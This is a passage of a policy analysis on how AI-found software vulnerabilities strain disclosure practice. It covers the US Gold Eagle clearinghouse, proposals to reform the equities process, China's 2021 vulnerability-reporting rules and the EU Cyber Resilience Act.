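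Most of the increase was in N-days. The number of zero-days exploited each month rose from eight to 11, which implies that the number of N-days rose from about 2.5 to seven. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches, software versions and public notices than to search for new flaws. August was an exception, with 22 zero-days, and it is too early to say whether a trend has started.

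These figures don't contradict Mosk's, because Mosk studied 13 large vendors while Google counted attacks on everyone's products. They also don't show that attackers favour AI-found flaws. VulnCheck identified 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026, and attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same rate as for all flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

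One of the exploited flaws shows how little time defenders may have to patch. An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI found it in BeyondTrust software, which organisations use to give staff and support technicians remote access to their systems. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Hacktron had disclosed the flaw, as a state would under a disclosure pledge, but organisations that took a week to patch were still exposed.

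Open-source projects can lose even those few days, because many discuss fixes in public before releasing them. Madhavapeddy, the Cambridge professor whose AI agents found a flaw from a rumour, said that when OCaml developers shared a patch for discussion, someone was probing a website for the flaw within about ten minutes (Willison, 2026, *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*). The developers would normally have released the fix within a week or two. The 45 days between a patch and full publication therefore offer less protection than they used to.

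### What a promise to report everything would involve

If a state promised to report every AI-found flaw, checking the findings would be harder than sending the reports. If each of a thousand unsorted findings about the video library took half a day to reproduce and assess, the four volunteers would need about six months of full-time work before they could start on the patches. The agency therefore has to check the findings itself or pay someone else to, as Anthropic pays its six firms.

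The need to check findings also affects when the duty to report should begin, which norm 13(j) leaves open. If the duty began when the AI system flagged a candidate, the state would have to report false alarms. If it began only when an analyst confirmed the flaw, the agency could postpone reporting by leaving a promising candidate unchecked. A long list of unchecked findings would not by itself be evidence of bad faith, since Anthropic's reviewers had reached only about a sixth of its candidates by November.

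Duplicate reports are hard to remove. Anthropic's report totals were lower in November than in October because the company discovered that many of its findings described the same bugs. Several governments running similar models on the video library would probably send the volunteers the same flaw several times in different words. Hashes like Anthropic's would not catch these duplicates, because two descriptions of one flaw produce different hashes. A national clearinghouse, such as the one planned in the United States, could compare reports within one country, but to find duplicates across countries, rival states would have to show each other details of unpatched flaws.

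The state would also need to rank the flaws it reports, and an AI system's own severity ratings are too unreliable to use alone. A government has an advantage over most other finders because its intelligence agencies may know which flaws a rival or a criminal group is already using. Telling the volunteers to fix those first could prevent more harm than hundreds of routine reports. The agencies might object that this would reveal what they know about the attacker, but the state could move a flaw up the list without explaining why.

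A ranked list also lets the state release reports at a rate the volunteers can handle. This is sensible but creates a loophole, because flaws waiting in the queue are secret, confirmed and unpatched, just like flaws in a stockpile. Anthropic has such a queue. Its reviewers had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, and maintainers had received reports on 1,862 of those that went through review. Some of the rest were duplicates or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many real bugs were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. An intelligence agency with a similar queue could exploit the flaws in it while truthfully saying that the volunteers were too busy to receive them. To be credible, a pledge that allows gradual release would have to bar the state's own hackers from the queue and limit how long a serious flaw may stay there. VulnCheck points out that delay also makes rediscovery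 more likely.

States would probably do the most good by helping with patches. In three weeks, companies used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over 20 times the number of open-source patches on the dashboard at about the same date. They could patch faster because they were mostly fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers. A state could attach a proposed patch and a test to each report, or pay maintainers for their time. When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it promised up to $100 million in credits for its model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, amounts that many governments could match.

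The volunteers would still have to examine any patch a government offered, and they would have good reason to distrust one from a foreign intelligence agency. A state could avoid some of this distrust by sending money and engineers through an independent body, as Anthropic does with an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers sort and process reports. Some maintainers may prefer to use AI themselves. A reader's comment under Schneier's post on the OCaml case quotes Madhavapeddy as saying that small projects lacked access to the best models and that his team "could use access now".

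### Who else can search this way

Mythos Preview was well ahead of other models in mid-2026, at least at writing exploits. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn flaws into working exploits, it scored 57.2. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7, Anthropic's best public model 38.1, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, 21.4. In his post criticising Glasswing, Schneier denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. ExploitBench does not directly measure that skill, but Mosk cites evaluations by the US and British governments and by academic researchers that put Mythos well ahead in cyber skills overall. Developers have since released newer models, so these scores are best read as a measure of the gap between competitors at that time.

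Other American companies have similar programmes. A week after Glasswing began, OpenAI launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, a security model available only to members of its "trusted access" scheme, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) names Microsoft's MDASH as another system adding to the number of newly discovered flaws. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, a period that began this month. It warned that these companies might release the models without safeguards against misuse.

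A company can restrict access to a model that runs on its own servers, but not to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. The UK AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, did about as well on cyber tasks as American models released four to seven months earlier. If the same delay applied to Mythos Preview, open models would match it between August and November 2026. It may take longer, because Mythos was an unusually large advance and GLM-5.2 scored less than half as much as Mythos on ExploitBench.

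A state does not need the best model to find flaws worth stockpiling. Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. State-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia already use AI for vulnerability research, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*. Nobody has published a count of the states that hold AI-found flaws. But most of the 30 or more states that were acquiring offensive cyber capabilities in 2017 could probably now run an open-weight model on popular software and have their own specialists check the results.

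Those states would not all find the same flaws. A government with access to the strongest restricted models could find flaws that others miss, while one that relied on open models would find more of the flaws that vendors and criminals are also finding, and would lose the use of them sooner. Open models do offer an intelligence agency more secrecy. An American company may have records of searches done with its hosted model, but if the agency runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the only evidence that AI found a flaw will be in the agency's own files.

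## Gold Eagle and the proposals to rewrite the US equities process

On 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Glasswing, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a US government clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, who take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is supposed to stop organisations from scanning the same code twice, find and confirm flaws, decide which repairs come first, and help distribute patches. On 14 July the White House announced that it was running, under the name Gold Eagle.

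The government now collects software flaws from outsiders so they can be fixed, but it still uses its equities process to decide which of the flaws it finds itself to keep secret. Neither the order nor the launch statement explains how the two efforts relate.

### How a report reaches the vendor

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The other main participants are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks, and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* noted that the launch announcement did not specify who would handle daily operations.

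Suppose a security firm uses AI to find the flaw in the video library and reports it. Gold Eagle's software checks the report and compares it with others to remove duplicates. According to Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, a report that meets CISA's requirements for coordinated disclosure opens a case in VINCE, CISA's existing platform for connecting finders with vendors. The four volunteers would then learn of the flaw. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* adds that a team of industry and government engineers ranks the flaws and works on fixes.

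Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says that anyone can report through VINCE, anonymously if they wish, and that the reports then go to Gold Eagle for sorting. But in guidance quoted in the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), CISA says Gold Eagle is where to submit AI-enabled reports in bulk and tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE.

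The government has not published its criteria for ranking reports. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference in August. The agency tells federal offices to start by patching vulnerabilities that attackers can demonstrably exploit, and it may apply the same test to incoming reports.

It is also unclear how long a flaw can stay private. CISA says its disclosure programme keeps its established standards. CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon University team that developed VINCE, normally publishes 45 days after a report, but its *Disclosure Policy* allows a shorter wait if attackers are already using the flaw and a longer one if it is hard to fix. Officials have not said whether Gold Eagle's findings follow that timetable. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists related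 open questions, including how long findings will be restricted to participants and whether all findings will be shared in the same way. If a large American bank learned of the video flaw weeks before a hospital in Kenya, the clearinghouse would have disclosed it to only some of the people at risk.

The White House (2026) said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, and an official told reporters that the scale of discovery was a "step function change". As of early December, the government does not appear to have published how many reports Gold Eagle has received, how many described real flaws or how many led to a patch. Anthropic publishes all three figures for its own search of open-source code.

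### Could an intelligence agency use a report first?

The order required the Treasury Secretary to consult the NSA director, among others, when forming the clearinghouse. The director also decides which AI models are capable enough at cyber tasks to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary scheme, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

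The launch statement names the Department of War but not the NSA, which is part of the department. The agency may only give advice, or its staff may work at Gold Eagle under the department's name. The NSA does take part in defensive disclosure work. The day after the launch, it joined CISA and British, Dutch and Japanese agencies in issuing guidance on best practice, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*.

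The order and the official statements neither permit nor forbid intelligence agencies to exploit a flaw that someone has reported for repair. The order describes the clearinghouse only as a way to find and fix flaws, which suggests that officials mean to send reports to vendors. But it leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and creates no right enforceable in court, so a company that learned the NSA had used its report could not sue under the order.

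The 2017 charter of the equities process helps a little by exempting flaws that come from security researchers or incident response if the government intends to disclose them rapidly. This resembles the British rule that keeps outsiders' reports out of GCHQ's equities process, but the US exemption depends on the government's intention, and the charter sets no deadline for "rapidly". Under the exemption, the board can't vote to keep the video flaw secret, which is good for the volunteers, but it also never rules on whether an agency may use the flaw while they write the patch. Maintainers need two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, which may be long enough for an agency to get into a foreign ministry's network, and intruders can sometimes stay after the patch arrives.

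The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sets a firmer limit. It shields companies from some legal risks when they share information about threats, and it lets federal agencies use that information only for listed purposes, mainly protecting computer systems and dealing with certain serious crimes and dangers. The list does not include foreign intelligence in general, but it does include tracing the source of a cyber threat, which is closely related to foreign intelligence. The Defense Department is among the agencies entitled to receive the information. The limit covers only what companies share under the act, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

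It is less clear whether the charter covers flaws that the clearinghouse finds itself. Officials said at the launch that it would search with restricted models such as Anthropic's Mythos. A flaw meets the charter's threshold for review if a government engineer runs the search, but the charter may not apply if a company's engineer runs the same search. The same question arises if the NSA searches software during the 30 days of early access. The order makes that access subject to "use" requirements but does not specify them.

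The government probably intends to send most reports straight to vendors, because companies would stop contributing if they caught it doing anything else. But a company deciding whether to contribute has to rely on that intention.

### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Most public criticism of Gold Eagle concerns companies' legal exposure rather than intelligence use. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026), a lawyer warned that a bank that reports its flaws could attract regulators or lawsuits. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration agency, made a similar point in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. A clearinghouse most needs reports of flaws that have no fix yet, and Barney said companies will hesitate most to share those.

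The government is relying on the 2015 law to protect companies that take part in Gold Eagle. A senior official told reporters that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed. Wiley's lawyers were not sure that the law, even while in force, covered everything companies might do through Gold Eagle, and suggested that companies also look for protection in the terms of participation.

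A second worry is theft. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, warns that a collection of unpatched flaws from many companies will attract attackers. The Shadow Brokers affair shows that the NSA could not protect its own collection, and Gold Eagle has to share its collection with many more people. At the launch, officials said they were still building a system for distributing details of flaws without leaks, although the clearinghouse was already collecting them.

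FDD also doubts that the government has enough specialists to judge which flaws are dangerous. The order expands a federal hiring scheme for security staff, but its funding provision is less helpful. It directs officials to look for grants for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, although detection is no longer the scarce part of the work. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* says open-source maintainers will probably be heavily involved, and many of them already can't keep up. An official promised to do "everything we can" for them, but the order sets aside no funds for repairs.

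Geller's experts were sceptical of the government's promises, but CISA's claims are more modest than the White House's. CISA says Gold Eagle will supplement the work of companies and volunteers. In that role, the clearinghouse could be useful even if it only removed duplicates.

### Healey and Daniel's argument

Gold Eagle can speed up repairs to flaws that others report, but it does not address those that agencies already hold. In September 2026, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argued that the coming flood of AI-found vulnerabilities "demands changes" to the process by which the United States retains flaws for offensive operations, and their subtitle refers to "moving beyond" that process.

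Neither Daniel nor Healey is a long-standing opponent of the equities process. Daniel explained and defended the policy from the White House in 2014. Healey, in his earlier study with Columbia students, called it "a good process for a critical function" while criticising the NSA over the Shadow Brokers leak. Their argument is therefore more persuasive than it would be from a group that had always wanted the government to disclose everything. They accept that most governments conduct offensive operations, but object to running those operations through a procedure designed for far fewer flaws.

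In July, Healey (2026) gave one reason for concern in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*. He expects that widespread vulnerabilities may again drive most incidents in the near term, as they did before attackers came to rely on deception. He recalls January 2003, when a worm called SQL Slammer spread so fast that the investment bank where he worked disconnected from the internet for a week to patch. If he is right, an equities board should give more weight to how many computers a flaw exposes than it has needed to in recent years.

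Others have reached similar conclusions. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a growing tension between the government's offensive and defensive interests as AI finds more flaws. The security company Rapid7 wants the United States to update the equities process and invest in the public catalogues. It also proposes that vulnerability records show whether an AI system has proved a flaw exploitable and whether attackers could combine it with other flaws. A board would need the same facts to judge many flaws quickly.

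### A review board with 10,000 flaws

Suppose American agencies use AI to find and confirm 10,000 flaws in a year, about the number of serious flaws that Glasswing's participants found in a month. If each board member spends 30 minutes on each flaw, the reviews would take 5,000 hours per member, or a year of full-time work for two and a half people. If the board disclosed 91 percent of the flaws it considered in fiscal 2023, it considered about 43, which would have taken each member less than 22 hours at 30 minutes per flaw.

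Half an hour is very little time to work out which hospitals run the video library. If a proper assessment takes two working days, each agency would need 80 specialists of the kind FDD says are scarce, rather than the two and a half people the government could simply hire. About 40 new flaws would arrive each working day, so with five days allowed for comments, some 200 would be open at any time. Annual reviews would add to the work: a board that withheld 9 percent of flaws would have 900 old decisions to revisit in the second year and, if none of those flaws dropped out, 3,600 in the fifth.

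Members under that pressure would probably start to accept whatever the submitting agency recommended. The board would still meet and vote, but in practice the NSA would again be deciding whether to disclose the flaws it held, as it did between 2010 and 2013.

There are at least four ways to reduce the load. The figures in the table are based on an assumed 30 minutes per flaw, and the shares are illustrative.

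| Change | Flaws the board considers | Hours per member | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic disclosure for classes covering 90% of flaws | 1,000 | 500 | Agencies may classify flaws to suit themselves |
| Disclosure unless an agency requests an exception, as for 3% | 300 | 150 | Agencies may request too many |
| Agencies decide, and the board samples 5% | 500 | 250 | A sample will usually miss a single grave mistake |
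| A cap of 50 retained flaws, with four candidates for each place | 200 | 100 | Agencies will keep the most dangerous flaws |

Automatic disclosure by class would settle many cases in advance. The government could publish a list of software, such as medical equipment, power-station controls and widely used open-source libraries, and report every flaw its agencies find there. The video library would be on the list, so nobody could argue for keeping its flaw secret to get two years of access to the foreign ministry. An agency would sometimes lose a source that a board would have let it keep, but the volunteers would hear about flaws sooner and outsiders could understand the rule. The government could also define a class by how easily others can find the flaws, for example by reporting every flaw that a publicly available model also finds. The stockpile would then exclude the flaws that rivals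 and criminals are most likely to discover.

Under a system of exceptions, an agency could still ask to keep any flaw, but the flaw would be disclosed unless the agency asked within a set time. The board could then spend five hours on each of 300 requests and use only 1,500 hours per member. If agencies could instead keep a flaw unless another member objected, the board would save just as much time, but overworked members would let agencies keep thousands of flaws unchallenged.

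Sampling is good at detecting frequent errors but can easily miss a rare disastrous one. If agencies had made 100 wrong decisions among the 10,000, a random sample of 500 would contain about five of them, and the chance of missing them all would be below 1 percent. If they had made only one wrong decision, about a flaw as serious as Heartbleed, the sample would have a 95 percent chance of missing it. Sampling is therefore better suited to checking a system than to running one, even if the board examined every flaw in widely used software and sampled only the others.

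A cap addresses the combined risk that worried British inspectors. If an agency could keep only 50 flaws, then to add another it would have to decide which one it valued least and report it. The total would stay at 50 however fast AI found new flaws. But a cap would not limit the harm those flaws could do, because the agency would keep the ones that give access to the most systems. It might also count several related flaws as one. The cap would need to include flaws bought under non-disclosure agreements, which currently escape review, or agencies would use such purchases to get around it.

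The most promising combination is probably disclosure by default, a short list of exceptions and a cap on their number, with sampling to check that agencies submit the flaws they should. This would allow agencies to withhold flaws in the strongest intelligence cases and give the board time to consider those cases. Gold Eagle would still have to get the other 9,950 flaws repaired.

### What the United States could change alone

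An administration could adopt these procedures without a treaty by putting them in a new charter and publishing the classes of software, the cap and the number of exceptions in the same document. It could also bar agencies from using a flaw reported to Gold Eagle for intelligence or military purposes until users have had time to install a patch. The agencies would lose little, since they would not otherwise have known about most of those flaws. The rule would also address whether agencies can exploit reported flaws before users are protected, which every foreign vendor is likely to ask.

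The case for the United States acting alone is strongest for software that Americans depend on. For software that runs mainly in a rival's ministries or factories, the agencies would want rivals to do the same. A low cap raises a similar objection. The United States could adopt one immediately, but it would reduce the world's stock of secret flaws only by the American share, and a rival that found the same flaws could keep using any that nobody reported.

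Some changes need the agreement of partners rather than rivals. For example, allies and sellers would have to agree to drop the secrecy terms they attach to the vulnerabilities they supply.

If more countries adopted automatic disclosure, they would also produce more duplicate reports. Gold Eagle could merge these only if other governments were willing to send their reports to a clearinghouse in which the US Department of War takes part.

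## Reporting to governments first: China's 2021 rules and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

Companies choose whether to send flaws to Gold Eagle, but Chinese and EU law requires vendors to report certain flaws to public authorities, often before a patch exists. A government could count either kind of report as disclosure under a loosely worded pledge, even though the authority that receives it usually can't fix the software.

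### What China's rules require

On 12 July 2021, China's industry ministry, internet regulator and Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, jointly issued rules on product vulnerabilities. The rules took effect that September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as in force. They cover vendors, network operators, and anyone who looks for or publishes flaws.

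Vendors have the heaviest duties, according to a commentary by two lawyers at a Chinese firm (Duan and Xie, 2021, *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*). A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must verify it, repair it promptly and report it to the industry ministry within two days. It must also tell the maker of any component that contains the flaw, and warn customers who may need to act. A vendor that refuses to correct a breach of the rules can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). Network operators must repair the flaws they find, but the two-day reporting deadline does not apply to them.

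People who search other companies' products for flaws may not publish a flaw before the vendor has dealt with it. If they think the public needs to know sooner, they must get the vendor's agreement and report to the industry and police ministries, which assess the information and control its publication. They may not release attack tools or exaggerate the danger. During major national events, they need the police ministry's approval to publish any flaw.

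China's rules also forbid researchers to give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's vendor. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, thought this would block the trade in exploits without stopping researchers from helping foreign companies. A researcher in Shanghai could still write to the four volunteers who maintain the video library, wherever they live, but could not send the details to a foreign coordinator such as CERT/CC, which might know which scanner and router makers also need a warning.

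The same limit could affect joint research. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers at universities in Finland and China used Chinese AI models to help find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technology meant to protect data against future computers. Read literally, the rules would stop a researcher in China from showing a Finnish colleague an unpublished flaw in a network product.

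Accounts differ on who must report to the ministry. Schneier wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. Duan and Xie list the two-day duty only for vendors and say the rules encourage others to report. The difference matters for flaws found by AI. In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, said its GLM-5.3 model had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). If Duan and Xie are right, Zhipu could report flaws in other people's software to the maintainers alone, but if Schneier is right, it would have to tell the government about all of them.

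### Alibaba and Log4Shell

The only well-known penalty under the new regime suggests that the ministry expects more than the lawyers' table implies. On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba's cloud business, emailed the Apache Software Foundation, an American non-profit, about a flaw in Log4j, a free library that programs use to record their activity. The flaw, which became known as Log4Shell, was one of the most serious in years because Log4j runs in televisions, cloud servers and many other devices.

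The flaw became public on 9 December. The industry ministry heard about it from a third party the same day, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. If Alibaba had told the ministry within two days of telling Apache, Chinese officials would have known about Log4Shell 13 days before the public did.

Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing threat information. The ministry made no public statement, according to *Apache Log4j bug* in the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. That article relied on a Chinese business newspaper. According to a notice that ZDNet quotes, the company had not reported the flaw "in a timely manner". Experts told the state-run Global Times, in *Alibaba Cloud suspended from security platform for failing to report software glitch*,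 that the suspension was a warning to other technology companies to put network security first.

Alibaba did not make Log4j, so the two-day rule for vendors may not have applied. The ministry may have thought it did because Alibaba's own products contained the library, or it may have expected more from a company that had joined the ministry's platform. Whatever the reason, a Chinese company that finds a flaw in foreign software now has a strong incentive to tell the ministry quickly.

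Alibaba could lawfully tell Apache about the vulnerability, but the ministry complained that it had not also told the government. A company in the same position today could report to both on the same day. This would not directly harm Apache, but officials would know about an exploitable, undisclosed flaw until it was fixed.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that studied Log4Shell, found that China could use its rules to get early access to new flaws and exploit them. But the board found no evidence that anyone had exploited Log4Shell before it became public, CyberScoop reported. The case is good evidence that companies face pressure to report to the state, but it doesn't show what the state does with the reports.

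### Whether the reports reach Chinese intelligence

The most detailed research on that question is Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of hand* (2023), a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. They used Chinese regulations, membership lists and government websites, and found two routes by which flaws can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

The 2021 rules require the industry ministry to share the mandatory vulnerability reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team. CNCERT/CC runs a vulnerability database and distributes its contents to technical partners, which are supposed to use them to protect customers. The partners include the Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security's 13th Bureau and Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem.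 One channel to State Security is therefore documented, but there is no public record of how many unpatched flaws pass through it, or how soon.

The other route is more direct, because State Security runs its own vulnerability database. The 2021 rules encourage voluntary reports to this database, among other places, from people who have no duty to report. Companies can also become official partners of the database, and 151 had done so by 2023, up from 15 in 2016. Partners must supply a certain number of flaws each year. Cary and Del Rosso added up these quotas and got a minimum of 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. That total is what the membership terms require, and nobody outside knows how many flaws the companies actually supply.

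The evidence of what State Security does with the flaws is indirect but fairly strong. Cary and Del Rosso think it "almost certainly" evaluates them for offensive use. They cite a 2017 statistical analysis by the security company Recorded Future, which found that the database had probably delayed publishing critical flaws while Chinese hackers used them. The ministry then removed the historical data from its website, which is hard to explain innocently. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, goes further and treats as fact that State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.

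Evidence about the effect of the 2021 rules themselves is weaker. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the rules a "likely" cause, but it had less than a year of data. CNCERT/CC's database of flaws in industrial control systems published a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso take this as a sign that the ministry was not passing reports to vendors. One foreign company told them it was sending its own flaws to the ministry and receiving none in return. They also attribute part of the decline to the database waiting for patches before publishing. No public account appears to trace a particular flaw from a mandatory report to a break-in.

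So far, AI does not seem to have made China more secretive about flaws in its own products. Mosk found no evidence that Chinese technology firms became more restrictive about disclosure after the launch of Glasswing. The firms published more of their own flaws than before, and more independent researchers received credit for finding them. These records can't show what happens to flaws that Chinese researchers find in foreign software, which would interest State Security more.

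### China's case for its rules

China's rules have purposes besides espionage. The Strategist's *China's vulnerability disclosure regulations put state security first* acknowledges this but warns that the rules create room for opportunistic attacks. The duties to repair flaws promptly and warn customers are sensible, and many countries have nothing as strict. The industry ministry also has a team that helps mobile app makers fix their products. Cary and Del Rosso think the ministry's database could give Chinese security companies a real advantage, because they could learn to detect attacks on a flaw before a patch exists. The companies would need access to the reports, which the researchers could not confirm.

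China also accuses American agencies of hoarding the flaws they find. In August 2025 an industry body, the Cyber Security Association of China, said American intelligence had used a zero-day in Microsoft's email software to control a Chinese defence company's mail server for nearly a year. Outsiders can't easily check this, but the general charge is hard to dismiss because the NSA kept its EternalBlue exploit secret for five years. The United States, in turn, objects that China collects other people's vulnerability reports before vendors can act on them. If a pledge addressed only one of these complaints, the other government would suspect that it was meant to put them at a disadvantage.

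InternetUA's *ШІ змінює правила кібербезпеки* (2026) summarizes a more practical criticism from Chang Che, a writer for The New Yorker, who argues that China has become good at gathering flaws but is much worse at fixing them in bulk. The example is a critical flaw in PHP that researchers at a Californian company found in August 2026 with an OpenAI model. A week after it became public, the United States had fixed more than a quarter of its vulnerable services and China only 4 percent. This comparison does not support the idea that early reports to a ministry lead to quick repairs, though one flaw over one week is a small sample, and the two countries' websites may differ in who runs them.

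### Microsoft's early-warning programme

Mandatory reporting in one country can also make vendors elsewhere less willing to share. Microsoft gives security companies in many countries, including China, advance warning of important flaws it is about to patch, so that their products can block attacks as soon as the patch comes out.

In July 2025 hackers broke into organisations around the world through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. Microsoft attributed attacks to three groups based in China and linked two of them to the state, which the Chinese government denied. Because the attacks began around the time of Microsoft's first patches, some researchers suspected that a member of the early-warning programme had leaked the details. In August Microsoft said it had stopped giving sample code that demonstrates a flaw to companies in countries that require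 them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including some Chinese companies. They would instead get a general written description at the same time as the patch.

Microsoft does not appear to have published any evidence that a member leaked the SharePoint flaws. The attackers had other ways to learn about them. A researcher had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint at a hacking contest in Berlin that May, and the first patches were incomplete, so someone could have studied them and found a way around them. It is unclear whether the Chinese rules would have required a security company to report a flaw in Microsoft's product. After the Alibaba case, though, Microsoft could not safely assume that such a company would feel free to keep quiet. The limits were a reasonable precaution even without a proven leak, but they delay protection for the customers of honest Chinese security firms.

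### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The EU's law applies to far fewer flaws. Its reporting duty, in force since 11 September 2026, covers only those being actively exploited in hardware or software sold in the EU. According to Benincasa, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix being ready. They file these through a single platform, which sends them to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

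Suppose the company that builds the video library into a hospital scanner learns at nine on Monday morning that criminals are using the flaw. It must send the warning by nine on Tuesday and the detailed report by nine on Thursday. If the patch takes three weeks to prepare, the authorities will know about the flaw for nearly three weeks before it is ready. The final report is due two weeks after the patch is ready. The four volunteers would generally have no such duty, because the Act mostly exempts people who give code away without doing business from it.

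The 24-hour deadline runs from when the manufacturer learns of the exploitation, however long it has known about the flaw. The reporting duty therefore does not cover AI-found flaws that nobody has attacked. Of the 1,061 AI-found flaws VulnCheck counted, the EU rule would cover at most the 14 that attackers had exploited, while the Chinese rule would cover all of them if their vendors were subject to Chinese law.

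### A store of unpatched flaws

In October 2023, while the Act was still a draft, senior figures from more than 50 organisations, including Google, Trend Micro and EFF, signed an open letter against the reporting duty. According to Benincasa, they warned that it could create a real-time repository of unmitigated vulnerabilities that several public authorities could see, possibly without adequate safeguards. Other experts feared that the details would leak or be used for further attacks.

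Recent figures allow a rough estimate of how many unpatched flaws the authorities could hold. Google counted an average of 11 zero-days a month under attack in 2026. Mosk cites a finding that such flaws remain unpatched for a median of nine days after the attack is detected, and for an average of 34 days because a few take very long. If vendors reported all 11 each month and each stayed unpatched for 34 days, the authorities would hold about 12 at any time. That is far fewer than in Anthropic's queue or a Chinese database that takes in every flaw. But attackers have already used all 12, so a thief would not have to sort through thousands of doubtful entries to find one that works.

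The final version of the Act addresses some of the letter's concerns. Manufacturers do not have to explain how the flaw works in the early warning, and their 72-hour report covers the general nature of the flaw and the attack, so they need not provide instructions for exploiting it. The national team that receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. It can delay this on cybersecurity grounds for as long as strictly necessary, for example while the manufacturer is coordinating a repair. In exceptional cases, even ENISA receives only an outline at first.

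These safeguards limit how many people hold sensitive details, which is the right response to the risk of theft. They do less to prevent misuse by the first recipient's own government. The signatories also wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, but the Act does not appear to contain one. Benincasa notes that EU law lets member states decide how to handle vulnerabilities they discover or acquire. A national response team that showed a report to its country's intelligence service might well break national rules or its own policy, but the manufacturer would have to rely on those for protection, rather than on the Act.

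Governments may not need the reports at all. Cary and Del Rosso argue that the United States would gain nothing by copying China and requiring companies to report to CISA, because the government can't defend private networks and vendors usually patch quickly. Their figure for the usual delay, nine days, dates from 2018 and 2019. The argument is persuasive for flaws that nobody is exploiting, but less so for the scanner, because a response team that hears of an attack on Tuesday can tell hospitals to disconnect the machines that day, three weeks before the patch.

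### How the two laws differ

| | China's 2021 rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Any flaw in the vendor's product | Active exploitation of a flaw in the product |
| First deadline | Two days | 24 hours |
| First recipient | Industry ministry | National response team and ENISA |
| Who may see it next | Police ministry and CNCERT/CC, whose partners include a State Security office | Response teams in other member states, with possible delays |
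| Limits on finders | No publication before a fix, and no details to foreigners other than the vendor | None in the reporting duty, which applies to manufacturers |
| Limits on intelligence use | None known | None express in the Act |

What triggers a report matters more than the deadline in judging how intrusive each law is. The EU's deadline is shorter, but its law requires reports only of flaws that attackers are already exploiting, and the public gains something from a quick warning about those. China's rules also cover flaws that only the finder and the vendor know about. These are the most valuable to an intelligence agency, and AI is finding them in the greatest numbers.

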